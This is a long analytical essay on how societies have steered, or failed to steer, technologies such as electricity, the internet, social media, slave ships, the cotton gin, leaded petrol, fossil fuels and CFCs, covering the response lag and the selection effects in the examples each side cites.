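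Using satellite images of the earth at night, the political scientist Brian Min found that democracies light more of the places where their people live than autocracies do, even after allowing for differences in income and population density. Politicians who need poor people's votes have a reason to run lines to poor villages. But democracies differ from autocracies in many ways that are hard to measure, so elections may not explain the gap. Elections are clearly not essential, since China had connected practically its whole population by 2015 without competitive national elections.

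About 1.2 billion people had no electricity in the mid-2010s. International agencies estimate that about 666 million people, or roughly one in twelve, still had none in 2023, more than 140 years after the first central power stations opened. Most of them lived in sub-Saharan Africa.

A connection doesn't guarantee much benefit, either. Masselus (2024) found that the households studied in rural Rwanda used about as little power in 2022 as in 2013. Most used it for lighting and charging phones, and only 23% owned any other appliance apart from a radio. By contrast, American farmers could borrow to buy pumps and washing machines as soon as the line arrived. Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram concluded in a 2020 article, cited by Econ Focus, that this credit was crucial to the American success and that programmes in other countries often left it out.

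## Has the internet been steered toward its users' interests?

Private companies built America's first electricity networks, and the government extended them to farms half a century later. The internet, by contrast, began with the American government, which paid for the early research, ran the main network until 1995 and then left it to private firms. The share of American households with internet access rose from under 19% in 1997 to 73% by 2006. Several public decisions made the network unusually open, but the officials who made them were mostly pursuing other goals. Deliberate attempts to change the internet for its users' sake came later, and it is much less clear that they have worked.

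### How the network came to be open

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, wanted a network that would keep working after an enemy had cut some of its lines. It funded work on packet switching, in which computers split a message into packets that can travel by different routes. Greenstein's *Nurturing the Accumulation of Innovations* describes how the agency gave university researchers large sums and let them decide how to proceed. The researchers wrote TCP/IP, the shared rules that tell computers how to address packets and what to do when some go missing. These protocols were not proprietary, so anyone could build on them. The researchers also developed e-mail, mainly because they wanted it themselves. Bob Kahn, one of the designers of TCP/IP, said that DARPA "would never have funded a computer network in order to facilitate e-mail".

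DARPA admitted few outsiders to its network, and some of the researchers it excluded started networks of their own. In 1985 it handed part of its network to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds civilian research. The NSF invested about $200 million over ten years, mostly in NSFNET, a network that linked universities. It barred most commercial use of NSFNET. Stephen Wolff, who ran NSFNET, saw no technical reason for the government to be the only operator, and in the late 1980s he began the long handover to private firms.

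Most large companies had shown little interest in the internet. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, preferred a different kind of data service and did not sell internet access until 1995. IBM was developing proprietary networks. A company with its own e-mail system had no reason to connect it to its competitors' systems. Greenstein argues that firms could agree on the government-funded protocols because none risked or gained much by doing so. Openness mattered again when Tim Berners-Lee, at the CERN physics laboratory in Switzerland, invented the World Wide Web. Most members of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintained the protocols, were indifferent or hostile to his idea, but they let him use everything they had built.

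American rules kept telephone companies from controlling the internet, which home users reached over telephone lines. Under Computer II, which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted in 1980, telephone companies had to carry the traffic of independent data services. The FCC also exempted those services from the per-minute charges that long-distance telephone companies paid. When it proposed to end this exemption in 1987, computer users and online services campaigned against what they called a "modem tax", and the FCC dropped the plan the next year.

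### Did anybody steer it?

Greenstein writes that rules such as Computer II "were not there to support the Internet". They came from an old principle that a telephone company may not choose its customers, and from the antitrust disputes that led to the break-up of AT&T in 1984. *Privatizing the Superhighway* (Levinson, 2015), a review of Greenstein's later book, quotes his judgement that the government circles responsible for the internet did not foresee its commercial growth or use.

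The telephone rules and the break-up of AT&T probably made internet access cheaper and let thousands of small providers compete, so they steered the internet even though that wasn't their purpose. But a lucky side effect is weak evidence that societies can steer the next technology, since measures with other aims can't be relied on to help users again. The campaign against the modem tax is a better example because users knew what they wanted, although it only preserved an existing exemption, and the online services had money at stake.

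Other countries give a rough idea of what would have happened without the American rules. Levinson notes that in many of them the national telephone monopoly got control of the internet. France's monopoly had already put terminals for an online service called Minitel into millions of homes in the 1980s. The network was useful, but services had to operate on the monopoly's terms, and the company closed Minitel in 2012. Even so, people in most rich countries were using the internet within a few years of Americans, on the same protocols. The American rules probably had more effect on how soon people got access, and how easily newcomers could offer them services, than on whether they got access at all. The timing was also lucky. Greenstein (2001) points out in *Commercialization of the Internet* that the NSF opened its network just as the web was taking off.

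Kesan and Shah, in *Fool Us Once Shame on You—Fool Us Twice Shame on Us*, a 2001 law review article, are much more critical of the handover. They accept that privatisation was the right course, but find that the government favoured its existing contractors and took important decisions without public input. A few large companies came to dominate the backbone, the high-speed lines that connect smaller networks. The government also gave one contractor a monopoly over registering internet addresses. That contractor sold for $3.9 million in 1995, and its market value later reached $21 billion.

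This does not contradict Greenstein's account, because competition was strongest among the firms that connected homes by telephone. That competition did not last either. In 2002 and 2005 the FCC decided that cable and telephone companies did not have to open their broadband lines to rival providers, and many American households were left with one or two suppliers.

### Liability and advertising

In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service, was legally responsible for a defamatory message that a user had posted, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. A service that removed nothing would have been at less legal risk. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Under Section 230, an online service is not the publisher of what others post, and it is protected when it removes material in good faith. The protection doesn't cover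 federal crimes or copyright.

Section 230 let websites carry reviews, videos and comments from millions of strangers without checking each one first. It also made it harder to put pressure on platforms through the courts. Victims of online defamation or harassment can sue the author, who may be anonymous or unable to pay, but usually not the platform that spread the post. European law gives platforms weaker protection, which they can lose if they ignore a complaint about illegal material. Much the same platforms dominate there, so they probably did not need such broad immunity to survive, though most of them first grew large under it in the United States.

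Courts have allowed some lawsuits over a product's design. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap, the maker of Snapchat, after their sons died in a high-speed car crash. The parents argued that a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed encouraged speeding. The court held that Section 230 did not protect Snap, because Snap had designed the filter itself.

Early websites tried to make money from advertising, subscriptions, listing fees or a share of each sale. For the first decade, most of the revenue went to the companies that connected people to the internet. According to Greenstein, these companies took in $39 billion in 2006, while advertising on American internet publishing and broadcasting sites brought in $2.9 billion. But households already spent more than three-quarters of their online time on sites that were free or supported by advertising. Social networks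 had a particular reason to be free, because serving one more person costs them almost nothing and even a small fee would drive away people whom other users had come to meet.

Stigler compared buying to voting. By that comparison, users who pay nothing have no vote, and advertisers have all the votes. A platform funded by advertising therefore earns more when people stay longer, whether or not they are later glad they did. Suppose a site earns one cent for each minute of attention, and a new design keeps 10 million people there for an extra ten minutes a day that they later regret. The design brings in an extra $1 million a day. Users could punish the site by leaving, but anyone who leaves alone loses touch with the friends who stay.

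### What the services are worth to users

Many internet services are free, so their prices don't measure their value. *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers, 2019) asked Americans whether they would give up a kind of service for a year in return for a stated sum. In 2017 the median person wanted about $17,500 to go without search engines, $8,400 for e-mail, $3,600 for online maps and $320 for social media. Most of these choices were hypothetical. In a separate experiment, the researchers paid some people to give up Facebook for a month. The median person wanted about $48 in 2016 and $38 a year later.

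*How much is social media worth?* (2018) describes auctions held by two other teams, in which people bid the amount they would need to be paid to stop using Facebook. Each winner received an amount set by someone else's bid, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. On average, people wanted more than $1,000 to stop for a year.

These sums are far larger than what Facebook earned from a typical user, which supports the claim that the internet benefited most people who had it. They may still overstate the benefit, because people with a strong habit will demand a lot of money to break it. Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues (2020) examined this in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*. Before the American elections of November 2018, they recruited Facebook users who were willing to deactivate their accounts for four weeks for $102, and randomly chose which of them would do it.

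The people who left Facebook gained about an hour a day and spent part of it with friends and family. They knew less about the news, but their political views became less polarised. They also reported being slightly happier, by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of happiness to about the 54th. Many continued to use Facebook less after the experiment ended.

Larger trials found even smaller effects. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) studied about 35,000 people before the 2020 election. Some deactivated an account for six weeks, while a control group did so for only the first. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for those who left Facebook and 0.041 for those who left Instagram. Either effect would move an average person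 up by about two percentiles. The Instagram effect seemed to come mainly from women under 25.

Noah Castelo and colleagues (2025) asked 467 volunteers to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Attention, mental health and life satisfaction all improved on average, and 91% of participants did better on at least one of the three. The 91% figure is weak evidence, because 87.5% would improve on at least one measure by chance if each were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others. The averages are better evidence, though many volunteers did not keep the block on throughout.

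In all of these trials, people left while nearly everyone they knew stayed. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) asked American university students how much they would want to be paid to quit a platform alone, and how much if other students quit too. On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while others kept using it, but would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. For Instagram the figures were $47 and $10. If these answers are typical, the sums in the earlier studies partly measure the harm of being left out. Users can't escape that harm by leaving on their own, so ordinary consumer pressure is unlikely to correct it.

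### What the internet did to governments, and what they did to it

In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya combined maps of 3G mobile internet coverage with surveys of about 840,000 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. Approval of the government fell as coverage grew. Phone companies might have built networks first in places where opinion was already changing, so the researchers also used the frequency of lightning strikes as an instrument for coverage. Frequent strikes damage equipment and slow construction, but have no obvious connection with politics.

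The effect was larger where the government censored the press but not the internet, and it disappeared where the government censored both. People's beliefs about corruption also matched actual scandals more closely once they had mobile internet. That looks like a gain for broad interests, since voters can't punish corruption they don't know about. But in Europe, the votes that governing parties lost went largely to populist parties, and whether that helped most people depends on what those parties did next.

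Rulers who lose support in this way have a strong reason to control the network. The American organisation Freedom House scores countries on 21 questions about internet freedom. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the overview of its latest Freedom on the Net report, found that internet freedom had declined for the 16th consecutive year. Between June 2025 and May 2026, conditions got worse in 16 of 38 countries and better in 8. Freedom House paused its coverage of 34 other countries this year, so these counts are hard to compare with those of earlier editions. The 38 countries are also not a random sample, because Freedom House chose them to cover a range of regions and regimes.

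The largest decline was in Iran. The authorities cut off nearly all internet access for 20 days in January 2026 while they killed thousands of people during protests. After the United States and Israel attacked in February, the government kept most of the population offline for about 88 days, the longest national shutdown that Freedom on the Net has recorded. By May, telecommunications companies were selling access to the global internet, at five times the usual price, to customers who agreed to let the authorities monitor them.

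Open protocols gave Iranians little protection because a government that controls the lines can cut them. In July 2025 Kyrgyzstan ordered every provider to send its international traffic through one state company, the kind of central control the United States avoided in the 1990s. Public pressure can reverse such controls. Bangladesh improved more than any other country and had its first year without a shutdown since 2016, but only after a mass uprising overthrew Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina in 2024. More than 280 journalists there still faced politically motivated charges in May 2026.

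### Australia's age limit as a late correction

Democracies began to restrict children's use of social media only after billions of people were already using it, so they faced the full Collingridge dilemma. Australia's parliament passed the first national ban for under-16s in November 2024, 18 years after Facebook opened to the general public. Since 10 December 2025, ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Platforms that fail to do so risk fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars (about US$35 million), but children and parents face no penalty.

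About two-thirds of parents support Australia's law setting a minimum age for social media. Businesses with their own interests also backed it. News Corp's newspapers campaigned for an age limit in 2024, soon after Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said it would stop paying Australian publishers for news.

Platforms had closed about 5 million accounts under Australia's social media ban by July 2026, in a country of 28 million people, according to the Associated Press article *Australia argues in court that social media ban is needed to protect children's brains* (2026). But in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) followed 408 adolescents from just before the ban to three months after it began, and found that more than 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. The most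 common age check they encountered was a request to state their age.

Barnes and colleagues also compared adolescents just under 16 with those just over it, since the two groups should differ little except in whether the law applied to them. They found no clear gap in social media use at the age limit. But they had planned the sample to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15 and rose from 80% to 89% among those over 16, so the law may have had some effect.

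*Early days, early insights* (2026), a larger survey by the online safety regulator eSafety, had similar results. Among 803 children aged 10 to 15, the share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1% in the first three months. The share who used such a platform at all fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%, partly because the law doesn't forbid children from watching videos without an account or through a parent's account. Half of the children who still had accounts said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age.

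Other figures from the regulator were more favourable. The Star's *Australia reports early success as under-16 social media accounts fall 37%* (2026) reports that account ownership fell from 49.7% to 31.3%. The regulator's figures may differ partly because its first survey after the ban, eSafety's *Under the new age restrictions*, questioned parents. By March, a third of parents did not know that their child had used social media in the previous four weeks, up from 23% before the ban. This is a drawback of the law if children now hide what they do online.

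The Australian government has responded by increasing pressure on the platforms. Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026) reports that the regulator is investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and that ministers plan to double the maximum fine.

Supporters of the ban argue that platforms' design exposes children to addictive use, poor sleep, depression and other harms, as government lawyers told Australia's High Court in November 2026. The government compares the ban to a minimum drinking age, which can be worth having even though many teenagers evade it. Bursztyn and colleagues' results suggest another argument, that a child who is the only one to quit social media misses out socially, but should miss out less if most classmates quit too. In eSafety's survey, the share of children who thought that those without social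 media were missing out fell from 43% to 36%, which is an early sign of this effect.

Critics reply that the harm is uncertain. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* that large reviews have found only small associations between social media use and adolescents' mental health. Reddit and a rights group, the Digital Freedom Project, have challenged the law in the High Court, arguing that it restricts young people's political communication. The mother of a teenager who was originally part of that challenge told reporters she was "fiercely afraid" of social media's dangers, but thought children would learn to handle them only by using it. The judges will probably take months to decide.

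Most Australian children reported little or no change in wellbeing after three months. This is weak evidence against age limits in general, because most of the children who had accounts still had them. So far the data show more about enforcement than about what would happen if children left.

Better enforcement would probably reduce privacy further. To find the users under 16, a platform has to check adults as well. It can guess ages from people's behaviour, scan their faces or examine their identity documents. Australia doesn't let platforms insist on government documents, which protects privacy but leaves them with methods that misjudge many teenagers. Identity documents can be exposed even where checks are voluntary. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor might have exposed 70,000 photographs of identity documents, which users had submitted to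 dispute Discord's estimate of their age.

Other governments are copying Australia before anyone knows whether its law works. Indonesia introduced its own ban in March 2026, and Britain announced one in June. By then 19 American states had passed age limits for social media, although courts had suspended most of them. Vesteinsson warns that repressive governments can use age checks to identify their critics. In April 2026 Turkey's parliament passed a bill, not yet in force by the end of May, that would require platforms to verify ages through a government identity system. The bill would tie every account to a real name, and Turkey routinely imprisons people for what they post.

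## Which important technologies did great harm before society checked them?

Democracies were slow to restrict children's use of social media, but societies took generations to respond to some earlier technologies, and in the meantime millions of people died or spent their lives in slavery. Optimistic accounts seldom mention these cases, although two of the technologies involved, the three-masted sailing ship and the internal combustion engine, are on economists' lists of general-purpose technologies.

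### The sailing ship and the slave trade

Bekar and colleagues point out that nothing could replace the three-masted ship on ocean crossings until the iron steamship arrived in the nineteenth century. European merchants used it to take manufactured goods to Africa, captives from Africa to the Americas, and raw materials back to Europe.

Historians know the scale of the transatlantic slave trade unusually well. SlaveVoyages, a database of some 36,000 slaving voyages, estimates that there were about 41,000 in all, and that 12.5 million captives left Africa and 10.7 million landed. About one in seven therefore died on the way. The average ship took on 304 people. Roughly a fifth of the captives were children. Before 1820, according to Misevich, Domingues and colleagues (2017), four enslaved Africans crossed the Atlantic for every European.

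The Atlantic slave trade could not have existed without the three-masted ship, because no land route led to the American plantations. Slavery itself is much older than the ship, and traders had long marched captives across the Sahara.

Slave ships were a catastrophe for the people they carried, but they made money for shipowners, planters, insurers, and the African rulers and merchants who sold the captives. Misevich and colleagues note that the trade involved nearly every Atlantic port, from Copenhagen to Cape Town and from Boston to Buenos Aires. People of moderate wealth could invest too, by buying shares in trading companies, and European shoppers got cheaper sugar. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that the profits helped pay for Britain's industrialisation. Later historians put the average return on British slaving voyages at a little under 10%, which was good but not extraordinary.

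In Britain, Quakers and Anglicans founded a committee against the slave trade in 1787. One of them, Thomas Clarkson, rode from port to port collecting testimony from sailors. In 1792 about 390,000 people signed petitions, and several hundred thousand gave up West Indian sugar. Most could not vote, and none stood to gain anything. Olson's theory suggests that such campaigns should be rare. Chapels and Quaker meetings had already organised many of these people for another purpose, which helped the campaign.

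The House of Commons voted in 1792 to end the slave trade gradually, but the House of Lords stalled, and Parliament didn't ban it until 1807. Enslaved people also applied pressure by rebelling. They rose up in the French colony of Saint-Domingue in 1791 and founded the independent state of Haiti in 1804. After tens of thousands more rebelled in Jamaica in 1831, Parliament voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire. It paid the owners £20 million, about 40% of a year's government spending. The freed people got nothing, and most had to keep working for their former owners until 1838.

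Most historians now accept that abolition cost Britain money, which makes it strong evidence that moral pressure can steer a technology. Williams thought that Britain gave up slavery because its sugar colonies were in decline, which would leave the campaigners little credit. The historian Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the British slave trade was still large and profitable just before Britain banned it in 1807. Roughly a quarter of all the captives, however, crossed the Atlantic after the ban, mostly to Brazil and Cuba. The Cuban trade ended in 1867, according to SlaveVoyages. Slavery itself lasted until 1886 in Cuba and 1888 in Brazil.

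### The cotton gin

The cotton gin belongs here because American institutions steered its use on behalf of slave owners, though it is not a general-purpose technology. Alexander Field, whom Bekar and colleagues quote, gives it as an example of a single-purpose invention with large consequences.

Eli Whitney patented the cotton gin in 1794. It removed the sticky seeds from short-staple cotton, the only kind that grew well inland. A worker could clean about one pound a day by hand and about fifty with a gin. American output rose from about 1.5 million pounds in 1790 to about 2 billion in 1860, and British mills bought much of it.

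The cotton gin saved labour in cleaning cotton but increased the demand for slaves. Cheaper cleaning made it profitable to plant far more cotton, which people still had to pick by hand. The number of people in slavery in the United States grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860. Most of this growth came from births, since Congress banned imports of slaves from 1808, so the number would have risen somewhat without the gin. Cotton also made slaves more expensive, and owners and traders moved about a million people from older states such as Virginia to the cotton lands farther south and west, often breaking up families.

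Planters could not have done this without help from the state. The Constitution counted three-fifths of the slave population in allotting House seats, which gave slaveholders extra representation for people who could not vote. Federal law required free states to return people who escaped. In the 1830s the federal government expelled Native American nations from land that planters wanted. Courts enforced mortgages secured on enslaved people, and several states made it a crime to teach them to read. While British petitioners were winning, the House of Representatives refused from 1836 to 1844 even to discuss petitions against slavery.

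Cotton farming with the gin did not depend on slavery. By 1880, fifteen years after slavery ended, Southern farms were still using gins and growing more cotton than in 1860, though many of the growers were poor sharecroppers whom landowners and merchants kept in debt. The gin also deserves less of the blame than schoolbooks give it. The economists Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode found that the average slave picked about four times as much cotton a day in 1862 as in 1801, which they attribute mainly to better varieties of the plant. Some Americans in the 1790s expected slavery to die out by itself, but it was still profitable on tobacco and rice plantations, so it might have survived without the gin.

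Abolitionists campaigned for decades, and slavery ended only after a civil war that killed at least 620,000 soldiers. During the war, hundreds of thousands of slaves fled to the Union army, which deprived the planters of their labour. About 180,000 Black soldiers fought for the Union.

### Leaded petrol

Early car engines "knocked" when part of the fuel ignited at the wrong moment, which wasted power. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that a little tetraethyl lead prevented knocking. Alcohol worked too, but anyone could make it, while General Motors could patent the use of lead.

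Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In 1924 five workers died and dozens went to hospital after making the lead additive for petrol at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, described Collingridge's dilemma 55 years before Collingridge did, warning that exhaust fumes would poison people in cities so gradually that nearly every car would depend on leaded petrol before the public noticed.

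The makers of the lead additive for gasoline suspended sales in 1925, while the US Surgeon General appointed a committee to investigate. In about seven months, the committee examined 252 men and found no good grounds for a ban, but it recommended that the government keep studying the question as more people used leaded gasoline. The government left most of that work to the industry. For the next four decades the leading authority was Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory at the University of Cincinnati depended on money from the additive's makers. Kehoe held that the human body naturally contains lead and copes with it below a certain level. Part of his evidence was that Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic had lead in their bodies, but they ate from lead-glazed dishes. Regulators who relied on him were subject to what Sunstein calls epistemic capture.

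Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had used lead to work out the age of the Earth, had no ties to the industry. Lead from the air and dust kept contaminating his samples, so he set out to learn where it came from. In 1965 he estimated that the average American carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe had taken the levels he measured as normal, but everyone he measured was contaminated. Patterson and his colleagues later found that lead in Greenland's snow had risen steeply since the 1940s. Patterson then lost research contracts, and the National Research Council left him off its 1971 panel on lead in the air.

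In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and his colleagues reported evidence that ordinary levels of lead exposure harmed children. They had measured lead in the baby teeth of Massachusetts schoolchildren, none of whom had obvious lead poisoning. The children with the most lead scored about four points lower on IQ tests than those with the least, after adjustment for their parents' circumstances, and their teachers found them more easily distracted. Two psychologists who had testified for the lead industry later accused Needleman of misconduct. Investigators found errors in his work but cleared him of misconduct, and later studies in several countries confirmed the main result.

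By then American refiners were already selling unleaded petrol because lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers had adopted to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970's limits on other pollutants. From 1974 most filling stations had to offer unleaded fuel. Regulators also limited lead on health grounds, and the companies sued them and lost in 1976. The amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely in step with the amount in petrol. That convinced many officials, who ordered a further 90% cut in the lead in petrol in 1985. A complete ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996. Pressure did cause the change, but for the first few years the protection from lead was largely a side effect of efforts to reduce smog.

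Poorer countries took longer to stop using leaded petrol. In 2002, 117 countries still used it, according to *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). UNEP then began a campaign with governments, companies and charities. Local oil dealers and lead producers resisted, and UNEP responded partly by helping refineries and partly with public blood tests, which persuaded Ghana, among others. Sub-Saharan Africa stopped using the fuel in 2006, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021.

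UNEP cites an estimate that the worldwide ban on leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths and saves $2.45 trillion each year. UNEP ran the campaign for the ban, and the total includes effects that are hard to isolate, such as lower crime, so the estimate is best read as a rough order of magnitude. In a narrower study published in 2022, Michael McFarland and two colleagues estimated that childhood lead exposure lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points, a loss that no law can reverse.

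### Carbon emissions

Engines that burn unleaded petrol still emit carbon dioxide, as do coal-fired power stations. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that the gas would warm the planet, and in 1965 a panel of scientists warned the American president that it might noticeably change the climate by 2000. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992 and have added to it several times.

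Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels nevertheless rose from about 9 billion tonnes in 1960 to about 38 billion now. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects a fall of 0.4% this year, to 38.2 billion, though the change could range from a fall of 1.5% to a rise of 0.6%. The main reasons for the projected fall are more solar and wind power and the conflict in Iran, which made oil scarce and expensive. Emissions from deforestation and other land use are expected to grow, taking the total to 43.3 billion tonnes, more than last year. At that rate, the chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C will drop below 50% in less than four years. Ritchie and Rosado (2026), in *Global CO2 emissions from fossil fuels are set to fall in 2026*, conclude that emissions have not yet peaked.

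The largest falls in emissions so far came from events that were not meant to reduce them. *Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, reports drops of 5.7% in the 2020 pandemic, 3.3% when the Soviet Union broke up and 1.5% in the financial crisis. Emissions rose again after each drop.

There is also evidence of steering. Total emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% in the decade before. In the ten years to 2025, 40 economies cut their fossil emissions significantly while growing, up from 22 in the previous ten, but these 40 produce only 26% of the world's fossil emissions. Solar panels became cheap partly because Germany and other governments paid high prices for solar power when it was expensive, and China then built panels on an enormous scale. In Arthur's terms, these governments subsidised the early adopters of the better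 technique until it could compete. Clean power and electric cars now offset about two-thirds of the growth in emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause.

The response to climate change is slow partly because cheap energy benefits billions of people today, while much of the damage will fall on poor countries and on people not yet born. Carbon dioxide also accumulates in the atmosphere, so the planet will stay warm for centuries after emissions stop, whereas lead in children's blood fell within a few years of the switch to unleaded petrol.

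### Why chlorofluorocarbons were different

Midgley also helped to invent chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies began selling around 1930 as a safe coolant for refrigerators. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans, foam and solvents. CFCs had too few uses to count as a general-purpose technology, but like carbon dioxide they are invisible gases that harm the whole planet wherever people release them. Governments agreed on a treaty only 13 years after the first warning, which gives an idea of how fast international control can be when nearly all the conditions favour it.

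In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. American shoppers began to avoid spray cans, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every country has since ratified it.

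The small number of producers made this easier. Five companies made nearly all of America's CFCs, and one of them, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's. Negotiators could bargain with a handful of firms, none of which depended on CFCs to survive. Large chemical companies could also expect to sell the replacements, which gave them a reason to accept a ban that smaller rivals would find harder to comply with.

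The threat of a law helped to produce those substitutes, which in turn made the law affordable. DuPont had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. It resumed the search in 1986, after governments had begun to negotiate, and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

People could also picture the danger. Newspapers printed satellite images of the ozone "hole", and most readers already knew about skin cancer. The hole's influence on the 1987 treaty is disputable, since scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused it, and Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, said that the hole was not decisive. It probably mattered more in 1990. The original treaty only halved production of the main CFCs in rich countries, but after scientists proved that CFCs caused the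 hole, governments agreed to end production altogether.

Countries also joined the Montreal Protocol out of self-interest. American officials estimated in 1988 that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of more than $3 trillion by 2165, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even acting alone, the country would have gained over $1 trillion. No country could expect similar gains from cutting carbon dioxide. Poorer countries got ten extra years and a fund to pay for the change, and any country that stayed out of the treaty lost access to trade in the chemicals it controlled.

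The ozone layer is recovering slowly. Ozone-destroying chemicals over Antarctica have declined by about a third since 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared, according to the World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Under current policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2066 over Antarctica and by 2040 over most of the world. Single years are a poor guide to this trend. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole ranks as the seventh largest in 48 years, according to NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency. NOAA attributes its size to unusually strong polar winds and says it would have been one to two million square miles larger if the chemicals had stayed at their peak.

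Even this treaty has been violated. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. The secret production could delay the ozone hole's recovery by about two years if most of the CFC-11 went into foam, which releases it slowly, according to one scenario in *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions*.

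A legal exemption may do more damage. In *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (2026), Reimann, Western and colleagues explain that the treaty lets factories use ozone-destroying substances as ingredients for other chemicals because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. The researchers now project 3.6%. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery* reports that without new rules, these emissions could delay recovery outside the polar regions by 6 to 11 years.

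### How the cases compare

The response lags in the table below have different starting points. CFCs had been on sale for more than 50 years before the treaty, but for most of that time nobody suspected them of doing harm. In the slave trade, victims and crews could see the harm on the first voyage. Better evidence would have done little for the enslaved people, who had no votes and whom the law treated as property. Leaded petrol's victims included the children of voters and company directors, and evidence made a great deal of difference once somebody outside the industry collected it.

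| Case | Response lag | Who bore the harm | What finally worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sailing ship and slave trade | About 300 years to Britain's ban, 350 to the end of the trade | Enslaved Africans and their descendants | Mass petitions, slave revolts, naval force |
| Cotton gin and US slavery | 71 years from the patent (1794–1865) | Enslaved Americans, and Native Americans who lost their land | Civil war and a constitutional amendment |
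| Leaded petrol | 71 years from the 1925 inquiry to the US ban, 96 to the global end | Children above all, in every country with cars | Independent research, smog rules, a UN campaign |
| Carbon emissions | 61 years since the 1965 warning, and still running | Poor countries and future generations | Nothing yet; cheap clean power has slowed the growth |
| CFCs | 13 years from warning to treaty (1974–1987) | Potentially everyone, through skin cancer | A treaty with few producers, new substitutes and trade penalties |

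## How does the choice of examples distort the record?

People who expect societies to steer AI well usually cite electricity, printing and the internet, while people who expect the opposite cite leaded petrol or the slave trade. Both sides' examples are real, but each side chose them knowing how they turned out. Selection effects like this occur throughout the history of technology. Most make societies look better at managing inventions than they were, though some make them look worse.

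### Lists drawn up afterwards

In *The Shock of the Old*, the historian David Edgerton (2008) argues that the usual lists of great technologies rest more on fame than on analysis. For the twentieth century, these lists nearly always include electricity, cars and aviation, followed by nuclear power, computers, rockets and the internet. Promoters were making much the same claims about these technologies before historians could have checked them. Edgerton is equally critical of economists' lists of general-purpose technologies. He asks why they include the steam engine rather than the heat engine, which would also cover petrol and diesel engines and gas turbines, and how electricity differs from computing if it includes electronics.

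Edgerton also points out that most inventions are never used, and that historians have mostly studied the early years of the few that later caught on. This leaves out technologies like the passenger airship, which many people in the 1920s expected to carry travellers across the oceans. The business collapsed after the *Hindenburg* caught fire in 1937, killing 36 people, and hardly anybody now lists the airship among the important inventions. An optimist who works from such lists therefore misses both a technology whose critics were right about the danger and an example of quick, effective pressure, because passengers stopped flying in airships.

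Wide adoption also doesn't show that a technology did any good. Edgerton thinks that rockets and nuclear power, which are on nearly every list, may well have made the world poorer once all their costs are counted.

### An end date after the recovery

Robert Allen's figures show that British wages had fallen far behind output by 1840, but that most of the gap had closed by 1900, when output per worker was about 177% higher than in 1780 and real wages about 150% higher. Judging industrialisation from 1900 therefore makes steam look like a technology whose gains workers shared, although most of the handloom weavers of 1820 were dead by then.

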